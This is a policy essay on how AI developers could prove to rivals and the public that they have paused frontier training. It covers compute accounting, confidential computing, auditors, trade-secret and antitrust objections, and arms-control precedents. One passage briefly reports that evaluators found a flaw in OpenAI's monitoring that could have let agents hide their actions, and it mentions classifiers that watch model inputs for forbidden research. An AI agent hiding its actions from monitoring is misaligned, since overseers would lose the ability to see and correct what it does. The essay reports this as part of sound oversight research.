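Training records contain much of what a developer most wants to hide, but confidential computing may allow a verifier to check them without reading them. The developer encrypts its records so that only one agreed program, running on particular hardware, can use them. Both sides inspect the program beforehand. It might add up the chip-hours and report only whether the number left unexplained is below an agreed limit. The hardware then signs the answer to confirm that it came from that program.

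Several chipmakers already offer versions of this, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But the hardware has a mixed security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. The signed answer would also be false if the records given to the program were false, even if the program ran correctly.

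Harack and colleagues would combine the method with a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together, and where neither could see the other's data. They would also use cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that a developer calculates from documents and can publish without revealing them. If the developer later shows someone a document, that person can repeat the calculation to confirm that the document hasn't been changed.

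Outsiders couldn't see the original schedules for the pauses of 2026, a weakness that a developer could now address with commitments. If Anthropic had published a commitment to its training schedule each month, it could later have shown an auditor the October version and proved that it included the November date. This would not prove that anybody had meant to keep to the date, but it would show that Anthropic hadn't written the schedule after deciding to announce a delay.

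### Six layers, three of them human

Baker and colleagues arrange the methods in six layers, each of which could in principle check the whole account independently. A verifier who used several would therefore not have to depend on any one. One layer uses security features inside the chips, another uses network taps, and a third combines power meters and other sensors with re-running the records. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

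The layers of verification that rely on people need the least preparation. Many people work on a large model. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting people at Microsoft, and Google's report on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff should regularly visit the verifier's office, so that a visit doesn't mark anyone as an informer. Staff could read what their employer had declared and say whether it matched what they knew.

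Nobody knows how often this would work against an organisation that shared the secret with only a few loyal people. Harack and colleagues consider such methods too unreliable to support an agreement without other checks. The methods may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know what a company is training.

### Why research is harder to check than training

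A developer that has not trained a large model may still be learning how to improve its next training run. To check whether progress has paused, and not just training, a verifier would have to examine research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers how governments could do this under an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence.

The paper, published in June, lists 28 candidate mechanisms. Eight are for secret projects and include whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to known developers, such as resident auditors and automatic review of research code, and five cover the use of declared chips. The other three would stop dangerous methods and models from being developed or spreading. Scher concedes that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. The mechanisms are ranked by informal judgment,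 so the list doesn't show that any would work against a determined cheat.

Small experiments are hard to detect because they need little computing power. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips, or roughly 10²¹ operations. In the earlier example, the developer's 100,000 chips do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Even if the developer accounted for 99.99% of these, the rest would be enough for about 30 such experiments. Ideas that nobody has tested yet are even harder to detect.

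Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. They also need a large training run to get the full benefit of an idea. Scher therefore suggests checking the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. This could reveal the results of research that inspectors had missed.

An auditor could adapt this to Anthropic's delay. If the company had sealed a copy of its training code in November, she could compare that copy with the code in use when the run began and see how much the company had improved its methods while it waited. Anthropic never promised to stop that research, but a rival would want to know how much the delay had set the company back.

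Skilled researchers are still scarce, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands are worth monitoring. If models can do most of the research themselves, however, a secret project will need chips and a capable model but hardly any people. Scher proposes automatic classifiers that would search models' inputs and outputs for forbidden research. Anthropic could use the same method to check its 14-day rule. Scher expects that developers could easily add AI research to what their classifiers already look for, but would find it much harder to prove to an outsider that the classifiers covered everything.

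### What one company could do now

Most of these proposals are for states, which is part of the difficulty. Baker and colleagues assume that a government might get its chipmakers, cloud companies and developers to cheat together, which rules out sources of evidence that a verifier could otherwise use. A verifier who trusts the chipmaker, for example, can read the performance counters already on the chips and doesn't need a separate power sensor.

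A planner who distrusts Anthropic may still trust some of the companies that sell it chips or rent it computers. These suppliers could confirm much of what Anthropic declared, but not all of them are neutral. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Google designs some of its own chips. A Chinese rival might also suspect American companies of covering for one another, and the verifier would then face the harder problem that the papers describe.

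Unlike a state, a developer also can't search a competitor's offices or order an intelligence agency to watch it. But the developer can make itself easier to check without waiting for a treaty.

| Task | One company, now | Several companies with a shared verifier | After more research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the clusters | Declare all of them, let an auditor count the chips, and ask landlords to confirm | Compare every company's list with suppliers' sales records | Track most advanced chips from the factory |
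| Confirm the declared work | Keep logs and checkpoints, and publish commitments to them | Re-run samples on a computer that all sides trust | Use signed records from guarantee processors |
| Rule out other work | Give an auditor the chip counters and rental records | Try out taps, meters and connection limits that all sides have inspected | Run reliable taps and meters across whole data centres |
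| Ask the staff | Protect whistleblowers, allow interviews, and have several employees sign each claim | Arrange regular private meetings with the verifier | Find out how often these methods catch a lie |

Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions could sign statements certifying that no forbidden research is under way, much as American chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Scher expects this to be cheap, but useless against a developer that is very good at cheating.

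A developer can't create a shared verifier by itself, because a rival has little reason to trust a device or data centre that only the developer has inspected. Two developers could set one up by contract, and a third could join later. They would need to agree on what the verifier may see and who pays if a faulty device interrupts a training run.

### If full proof is not yet possible

A developer that can't fully prove its restraint should still provide the weaker evidence it has, since agreements don't require certainty. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told the Senate in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he defended the checks in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as good enough.

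How much proof is enough depends on whether a training run large enough to matter could still go undetected. If the planner's company would lose its position only to a run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the developer in the example has already told her what she needs to know about its declared clusters. If it could lose its position to a much smaller run, 90% isn't enough, and she should ask for a better account or agree to a shorter pause.

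The developer could state the limits of its evidence in the same terms. It might say that it can account for 90% of its chip-hours, that the rest would allow a training run of at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and that an auditor has checked the list of clusters but not the power readings. This would be much more useful to a rival than a bare statement that training has paused.

Records are worth keeping even if nobody can examine them properly yet. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely so that verifiers can analyse them later with better methods. This might deter cheating now, since a company would not know what those methods could reveal.

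Developers could also help pay for the missing tools. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for research on flexible hardware guarantees in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms after an announcement in 2025. Anthropic expects to put $1 billion into embedded evaluation, and 1% of that would be more than twice the 2024 total.

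## Do trade secrets, security or the law excuse silence?

A developer may have reasons to withhold evidence that would support its claim of restraint. The evidence might reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Disclosing it might also create problems under competition law, which limits what rivals may arrange with one another, or securities law, which governs what a company tells its investors.

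Trade secrets, security and the law could each be a legitimate reason for silence or a convenient excuse. To tell which, an outsider should ask whether this particular disclosure would cause the claimed harm, and whether a less revealing check would settle the same question. For example, a bank can let an accountant count what is in its vault without showing the vault to customers.

### Which facts are worth stealing?

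Under American law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Much of what a frontier developer knows fits this definition. The developer may need years of experiments to settle a model's architecture (how its parts are arranged and connected) and its data mixture (the proportions of code, books, web pages and other text that it learns from). A competitor that learned either could use it in its next training run.

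A planner who wants to know whether Anthropic has begun pretraining needs to know only what computers Anthropic has, what they have been doing and when the run was due to start. Some of this is already public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company's prospectus discloses an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI into 2029. The prospectus also discloses that Anthropic expected SpaceXAI, a competitor that makes the Grok models, to finish delivering the capacity in December 2026. After telling investors all this, Anthropic could hardly call the ownership of its clusters a trade secret.

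| Record | What a competitor could learn | A less revealing check |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the clusters | Little that isn't public | None needed |
| When a run started | Roughly when the next model may arrive, but not how it works | An auditor confirms that the run did not start before a stated date |
| Chip-hours used by each job | The size of each run and the company's priorities | An auditor reports only the total left unexplained |
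| Training code and architecture | Methods to copy | An auditor re-runs a sample on a computer that both sides trust |
| Data mixture | Methods to copy | None needed, unless the auditor re-runs the training |

A start date has some commercial value, because it helps a competitor time its own release. But Anthropic has announced the month, so it can't cite secrecy as a reason not to confirm it. It can object only to whatever else the evidence would reveal.

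Secrecy is a better excuse for refusing the strongest checks. An auditor who re-runs part of a declared training job needs the code and the data, which competitors would want. But a company doesn't lose legal protection for a trade secret by showing it to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential. Confidential computing might let the auditor check some of the records without reading them.

OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures even though they would help competitors. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that such figures therefore can't be very sensitive commercially. That goes a little too far, since OpenAI may have given up a real competitive advantage because it thought publishing was worth it. Its decision does show that a leading developer can give away some useful information for the sake of safety.

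### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

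The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard was for the developer's employees to watch the evaluators as they worked. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Supervising auditors and barring them from working for two developers at once would both make it harder to check a pause. A developer that watches an auditor work learns which records she finds suspicious, and an engineer may not tell her much with a colleague in the room. A ban on working for two developers at once could rule out the shared verifier that two rivals would need to check each other's restraint. The developers could protect most of their secrets by letting one organisation send a different team to each company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have shared an evaluator before, when they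 all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the same four weeks at every company.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to approve reports until they had learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

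Anthropic has a reasonable case for reviewing a new firm's draft report, since the firm may not recognise a secret. But Anthropic could deal with that by removing the secret. If it can also block the report, it can keep readers from seeing a finding it dislikes, or from knowing that there was one.

### Confidential or merely unfavourable?

Under OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

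This is a good rule, but it depends on who decides what counts as confidential. If a finding is both confidential and embarrassing, the developer has a permitted reason to remove it. The category can also be broad. METR's (2025) review of OpenAI's safety tests for an open model originally mentioned differences between a published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considered the contents of drafts confidential. METR did so, and says its conclusions did not change.

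The deletion may have mattered little there, but an auditor of Anthropic's delay would have to rely on the company's original schedule, which is a discarded plan. If a developer may treat every discarded plan as confidential, the auditor could see the schedule but be unable to tell readers what was in it. She could avoid this by agreeing in advance that she may publish one fact from the schedule, such as whether it included a run in November.

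To show readers how much the redactions matter, METR opens its report on the four companies by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) made the same statement about the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An auditor of a pause could likewise state that none of the redacted material bears on whether the run had begun.

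Such a statement covers what the developer removed, but evaluators may also hold back without being asked. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the attack, but said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. This affected their judgment when they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Redaction rules can't remove the incentive to be gentle when an auditor needs the developer's permission to return. More than 200 researchers have now signed the letter on evaluators' independence, which also asks for protection from retaliation.

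### Helping thieves and attackers

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that hackers working for governments could steal its data, that someone could get a job there under a false identity, and that outsiders could pressure its employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An embedded evaluator is one more insider a thief could bribe, threaten or impersonate.

How much an inspector adds to the security risk depends on what she can access. If she could copy the model's weights, a single mistake could let criminals obtain a dangerous model. But she can check that a training run has been postponed by using schedules and computing records on a machine that holds nothing else, so a thief would learn only when Anthropic's computers were busy.

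A detailed report can be dangerous even if nobody steals anything. METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that could have let agents hide their actions. A description of the flaw would have helped an attacker before OpenAI repaired it, but was much less useful afterwards. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give the company a few months to fix them before publishing the details. If developers did the same with audits, they could protect their systems and still give the public the evidence later.

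Some facts stay sensitive for longer, such as how a company guards the computers that store its weights. An outsider may need such facts to judge Anthropic's main reason for delaying its next model, which was that its security was too weak for that model. But she can find out whether Anthropic delayed the model without them, so security rarely justifies refusing to show an auditor that a developer paused, though it may justify telling only a government expert why.

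### Why states refuse inspectors

States have a harsher version of this problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries spend so much on weapons when they could agree to limit them and save the money. They argue that inspectors who could detect cheating would also see things that would help an enemy, such as the weak points of a military base. The usual explanation, that each country fears the other will cheat, can't be the whole explanation, because a country can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

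In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. The first has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + d(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

- d is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt to arm.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period. If it does, everyone finds out.
- S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for keeping the agreement.
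- G is what the cheating state would gain from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished.
- k is the cost of the attempt.
- δ is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with this one.

The left side is the reward a cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2, G = 8 and k = 0.2, the condition holds only if d is at least 0.61.

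If spies and satellites can't achieve that, the state has to admit inspectors. But the more the inspectors see, the better the other side would do in a war, and beyond some point it would rather attack than keep the agreement. If inspections reach that point when d is only 0.5, no amount of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspections until any cheating was sure to be detected.

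Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them when sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction helped to persuade others that Iraq was hiding weapons, and contributed to the war of 2003. Similarly, when an AI developer turns an auditor away, the refusal counts against it, but the developer may be hiding something other than what a planner suspects.

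Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself.

How bad the trade-off is depends partly on what other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare two nuclear bans. Inspectors could check a ban on producing bomb material at a few large plants, but a ban on making that material into weapons might require them to search many military bases. A data centre is like a base in some ways, since it may hold the weights, the code and customers' data. But a developer can take its usage records elsewhere for inspection without exposing those other secrets,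 which would be harder to do with missiles on a base.

American developers have a weaker excuse for silence than states do, partly because a rival company can't invade. They also have legal remedies. If an auditor leaks Anthropic's secrets to OpenAI, Anthropic can sue them both, while Iraq had no court that could have stopped the United States from using what inspectors had seen. The excuse is stronger between an American developer and a Chinese one, because neither could count on the other's courts and both governments might want the secrets.

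### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors test a claim while the inspected state protects unrelated secrets. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice almost anywhere on the other's territory. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random.

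Under the convention, an inspected state that uses these rights to refuse full access to a place must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing forbidden is going on there. A developer that cites trade secrets should accept the same condition.

Inspecting a random sample of halls can protect many secrets without weakening the check much. Suppose a developer has 50 halls of computers and is secretly training a model in 10 of them. An auditor who picks 10 halls at random, and who would recognise the training if she saw it, has about a 92% chance of finding it in at least one hall. She never enters the other 40. If the secret training filled only one hall, her chance would be 20%, so the method suits large runs.

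No state requested one of these short-notice inspections in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how well managed access works when suspicion is greatest. But inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under rules that protect confidential business information.

Negotiators tried for more than six years to add similar checks to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. Their draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them chosen at random, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. It also provided for managed access. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would do little to reveal cheating and would put its biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk.

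A sample from a chemical plant can show whether a listed nerve agent is present without revealing anything else to the inspectors. Biological weapons are harder to rule out, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny amount, in the same equipment it uses for vaccines, and clean up afterwards. The strain a drug company uses may also be its most valuable secret. So a visit would have exposed more of an honest company's secrets than a chemical inspection does, and would have been less likely to catch a government that was cheating. America's European allies had supported the draft anyway, because they thought imperfect checks were better than none.

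A large training run is more like a chemical weapons plant, because it needs a great deal of equipment and an auditor can look for the run without learning how the model works. Small experiments on new training methods are more like biological weapons work, because they leave little trace and the method is the secret. A developer can therefore make the American argument of 2001 with some justification when it refuses to open its research, but not when it refuses to let anyone check its claim that it has not started pretraining.

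### When rivals may not agree to slow down

A developer might say that competition law forbids it from reassuring its rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight says that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as automatically illegal, and that a safety motive is unlikely to excuse them. Courts judge other agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. An agreement to slow AI development looks a lot like a limit on output. The firm thinks competitors face much less legal risk if they invest in safety research together and each set their own timetable.

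On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow down, which they said would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies largely on what the companies' leaders said in public on 12 September, when Amodei called for pacing and the others expressed support. A court may well decide that these statements don't amount to a contract. Even the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which leaves room for a developer to pause alone and prove that it has.

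Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss some safety questions. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because they may be trying to keep new competitors out (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported. After these statements, OpenAI would find it hard to blame competition law for its silence.

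Lawyers disagree about how far existing law protects a joint slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at what the companies intended. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Cooperation can make products worse. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner engines, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

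The safe harbours are narrow:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research ventures that qualify. If the partners have notified the government, anyone who sues them can recover only actual damages, not triple. The act protects companies that do research together, which is not much help to companies that agree to do less of it.
- A government statement of 2014 reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.
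- General guidelines on collaboration between competitors used to include safety zones, but the government withdrew them in December 2024. It asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 and had issued none by July, according to aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*.

None of this stops a developer from publishing evidence about its own pause, because Section 1 applies to agreements and it has agreed with nobody. But the wording of the announcement matters. "We have postponed this run, and here is the auditor's report" describes only one company's conduct, while "We will keep waiting if you do" sounds like an offer, and the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that merely invited a competitor to collude. This is awkward because a conditional offer is the right move in an assurance game and the fairest thing to ask of a rival. A developer can reduce the risk by addressing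 the offer to the government as a proposal for a law.

Information about the past is usually safer to share than plans. If Anthropic told only OpenAI when it would next start training, the two could more easily coordinate their releases. If it told everyone that it had trained nothing in November, customers and competitors would get the same information.

An auditor lowers the antitrust risk if she keeps each company's information separate. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent appeals over software that recommends prices. In both, the claim depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public data. The same reasoning suggests caution about an auditor who collects every developer's plans and tells each what the others intend, although training schedules are not prices. She would do better to examine each company separately and publish whether it kept its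 own promise. Holland & Knight point out that embedding evaluators requires no coordination between competitors.

Two developers that contract to hire the same verifier face more antitrust risk, especially if the contract also commits them to pause. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the arrangement. Officials seem willing to listen. In April the acting head of the department's antitrust division said he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), and his successor has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. But a favourable answer would not stop private subscribers from suing.

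### What a newly listed company may hesitate to publish

A company going public has to be careful about what it says outside its prospectus. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft registration statement, it gave no price or number of shares and said the notice was not an offer to sell anything.

Securities law can discourage disclosure for a while after a company lists its shares. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to publish perplexity scores like OpenAI's in November, but thought securities law might prevent it. Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December. Investors might also sue because the prospectus had left out such an important number, since Section 11 covers material omissions as well as false statements. They could then challenge every choice that went into calculating the number. Mowshowitz admits he doesn't know how serious this risk is.

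The excuse is weaker for the delay than for perplexity scores. EconoTimes reported that the October prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in Anthropic's frontier training, so a delay was not news to investors. Mowshowitz points out that the same prospectus said Amodei's call for pacing did not describe the company's own timelines, so an auditor should confirm only the one delay and not suggest a wider policy. Amodei also announced the six-week delay on 30 November, during the quiet period. If the company's lawyers could accept that claim, they would need a special reason to object to an auditor confirming it. They might object that the confirmation would include other facts that were not in the prospectus, but an auditor could leave those out.

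After the quiet period, being listed is not much of an excuse for silence. Microsoft has been a public company for decades and published its perplexity score within days of OpenAI's. American law also gives listed companies some protection if their forecasts turn out wrong, as long as the forecasts came with meaningful warnings. The protection does not cover statements made in an initial public offering, so Anthropic can speak more freely about its plans now than it could in October.

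Securities law affects whom a developer may tell. Under Regulation FD, a listed company generally can't give important information privately to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, without also telling the public. Telling a rival privately could break this rule if the rival owns shares in the developer, as Amazon does in Anthropic. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential, so a developer can show its schedule to an auditor who has signed such an agreement, and then publish the auditor's conclusion to everyone at once.

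### When the excuse is good

Sometimes no check could show whether a developer is restraining itself without doing serious harm. A developer shouldn't publish a security flaw that it can't yet fix, or give a competitor its research notes to prove that it has stopped a line of research. It also shouldn't sign an illegal pact to reassure a rival. In those cases, it has no duty to provide evidence in that form.

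A developer with a good reason to withhold a record may still have a duty to provide some other evidence, and that reason does not justify withholding the record from everybody. Trade secrets, security and the law are weaker excuses for silence about the postponed pretraining than about any other claim that Anthropic or OpenAI made in 2026. An auditor could publish a one-sentence verdict on that claim without revealing the architecture, the data or the security weaknesses.

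If even that is impossible, the developer can still qualify its claim. It should name the kind of record it is withholding and explain why. If the reason is temporary, such as a quiet period or an unrepaired flaw, it should also say when it expects to produce the evidence.

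## How much must a developer reveal when rivals reveal nothing?

Suppose an auditor was ready to confirm in one sentence that Anthropic had not begun the training run it had postponed, while every competitor kept its training plans secret. Publishing the sentence would endanger nobody, but Anthropic's managers might still ask why their company should be the first to disclose.

A developer whose rivals reveal nothing has a reasonable case for waiting. A competitor could use the auditor's verdict to time its own training run and offer nothing back. Anthropic would also have less to bargain with, since rivals won't trade for information they already have. And an open company attracts more criticism than a closed one. METR and Redwood could find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring only because OpenAI let them in, and a developer that lets no outsiders in never has to answer for such a report.

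But if every developer reasons like this, none will disclose anything, even if they would all prefer to be open together. Some disclosures, such as an auditor's one-sentence verdict, also give away far less than others, such as training code. And a developer can't wait for rivals before disclosing evidence about danger to the public, because the public's claim to that evidence doesn't depend on what rivals do. The managers' question is therefore about evidence that would mainly help competitors.

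### Does a rival's unwillingness excuse a developer?

The philosopher Robert Goodin examined this kind of excuse in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012). Suppose two hikers ought to carry an injured man down a hill, and neither can do it alone. If one refuses, Goodin argues, the other is excused only if he would have done his part had the first been willing. If both are unwilling, neither is excused by the other's unwillingness.

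Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI ought to slow down together, and neither would achieve anything by slowing down alone. OpenAI's refusal would then excuse Anthropic only if Anthropic would slow down once OpenAI agreed. Although outsiders can't see whether a company is willing to do this, they can see whether it is prepared to. A developer that keeps no usable logs, has chosen no auditor and has never said what evidence it would accept couldn't do its part even if its rival agreed tomorrow.

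A rival's refusal also excuses a developer only from steps that require the rival's participation. An auditor can check Anthropic's delay whether or not anybody audits OpenAI. So OpenAI's refusal might excuse Anthropic from a longer pause, but it is a poor excuse for withholding evidence of a pause that Anthropic says it has already taken.

A developer might reply that nobody has a duty to slow the whole field, because only the developers together could do it and they are not a group that can make decisions. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins also doubts that individuals can have a duty to do what only a group could do. But she argues that they can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group, which would then have the duty to act. *Group Duties*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes her as saying that people who are not yet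 organised have "a duty to be responsive to the others" so that they can form a group or bring about the result. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins adds a duty to signal that one is willing to coordinate.

Aas goes further in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, arguing that even an unorganised group has an obligation if each member is obliged to be ready to do its part and if their readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act.

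These arguments would require a developer only to propose terms, respond to others' proposals and keep records that a verifier could use, which is much less than full openness. Anthropic's conditional offer in June went some way towards this. An offer that listed the records it would open and what it wanted in return would go further. Little of this helps a competitor, so competitive harm is a weak reason to refuse. But a company that means to keep racing could make the same offer, so a rival needs a way to tell whether the offer is sincere.

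### Osgood's graduated steps

In 1962, during the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood published his scheme for two sides that are each waiting for the other to move. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a small conciliatory step without negotiating first. If the other side responds with a comparable step, the first side takes a larger one, and so on.

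Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that a step must be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side that takes it, but "large and indisputable enough" to convince the other side that something has changed. If the other side doesn't respond, the first side can reverse the step without losing much.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of Osgood's rules:

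- The first side should take greater risks only as the other side reciprocates.
- It should vary its steps, and not confine them to weapons.
- The other side should not be able to predict a step before its announcement.
- The first side must sincerely intend to reduce tension, because insincerity will soon show.
- It should announce each step publicly before carrying it out, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a response.
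- It should keep going for a considerable time whether or not the other side responds at once.

Verification is not among the six, but a step is hardly indisputable if the other side can't check it.

President Kennedy's first step was easy to check. On 10 June 1963 he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect an explosion. Within five days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and a treaty against atmospheric tests followed that summer. By autumn the exchange was stalling. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought its success was one reason, because the Soviet Union had begun to make its own offers and Washington worried about losing control of the process.

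In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too (Bidgood and Revill, 2026). The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill's study of three such initiatives, covers too few cases for firm conclusions, but one of its suggestions is to act when both sides are at a similar stage in modernising their weapons. Timing can matter for AI developers too, because a developer that has just finished pretraining gives up little by pausing, while a rival halfway through a run would have to give up much more to match it.

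Even a sincere step may persuade nobody without evidence. In an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2000), an American told a Russian counterpart that the US Navy had taken nuclear weapons off its ships and no longer required sailors to train with them. The Russian replied, "I don't believe you." His own navy had removed its warheads too, but it kept the training requirement because no treaty had ended it, and he assumed the Americans would have done the same. A planner whose own company would never voluntarily accept a six-week delay may doubt Anthropic's delay for the same reason.

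Bidgood and Revill therefore advise anyone taking such a step to define its scope and limits clearly, and to show publicly that they have kept their word even if nobody reciprocates or believes them. To get rivals to respond, they also recommend steps that are costly and hard to reverse, which seems to contradict Osgood. In the earlier example of costly signals, a dishonest company would accept any loss that an honest one would, so a developer should worry more about how convincing a step is than about how much it loses by taking it. Disclosures are hard to reverse in any case. Anthropic can end a pause that nobody has matched, but it can't take back a training log that a competitor has read. A developer therefore has good reason to start with disclosures that would do little harm if rivals never responded.

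### A sequence for one developer

Anthropic could publish a sequence of this kind, including what it would count as a reply at each stage.

| Step | What Anthropic discloses | What it waits for first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A monthly cryptographic commitment to its training schedule, and a definition of the runs that its promise covers | Nothing |
| 2 | An auditor's verdict on whether the postponed run has begun | Nothing |
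| 3 | An auditor's figure for the largest run that its unexplained chip-hours would allow | A rival lets an auditor check one claim about its own training |
| 4 | A sample of its training work, which a verifier trusted by both companies re-runs | The rival publishes a comparable figure for its chip-hours |

Anthropic could safely take the first two steps even if no rival responded. The commitments in step 1 are worth making even then, because a developer can't make them later. Anthropic could promise to continue both steps for a year, as Osgood's last rule suggests, so that a rival whose lawyers need six months to approve an audit still has time to respond. If a rival did less than the table specifies, Anthropic could repeat the same step and explain what was missing. It would never have to take the third step for a company that had shown nothing.

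Success at the early steps doesn't guarantee success at the later ones. In *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021), an earlier article on Osgood's scheme, Bidgood cites another scholar, Wheeler, who objects that a partner who behaves well when little is at stake may not do so as the stakes and the temptation grow. A company might exchange audit reports for a year to build trust and then cheat on a pause that could decide the race. Osgood seems to have seen the danger, since his 1980 list of rules puts much more weight on protecting the first side if the other defects. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence from the rival for each larger step, not just a good record on the smaller ones.

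### Can openness make a race more dangerous?

Openness may hurt everybody else as well as the developer, if developers race harder when they learn more about each other.

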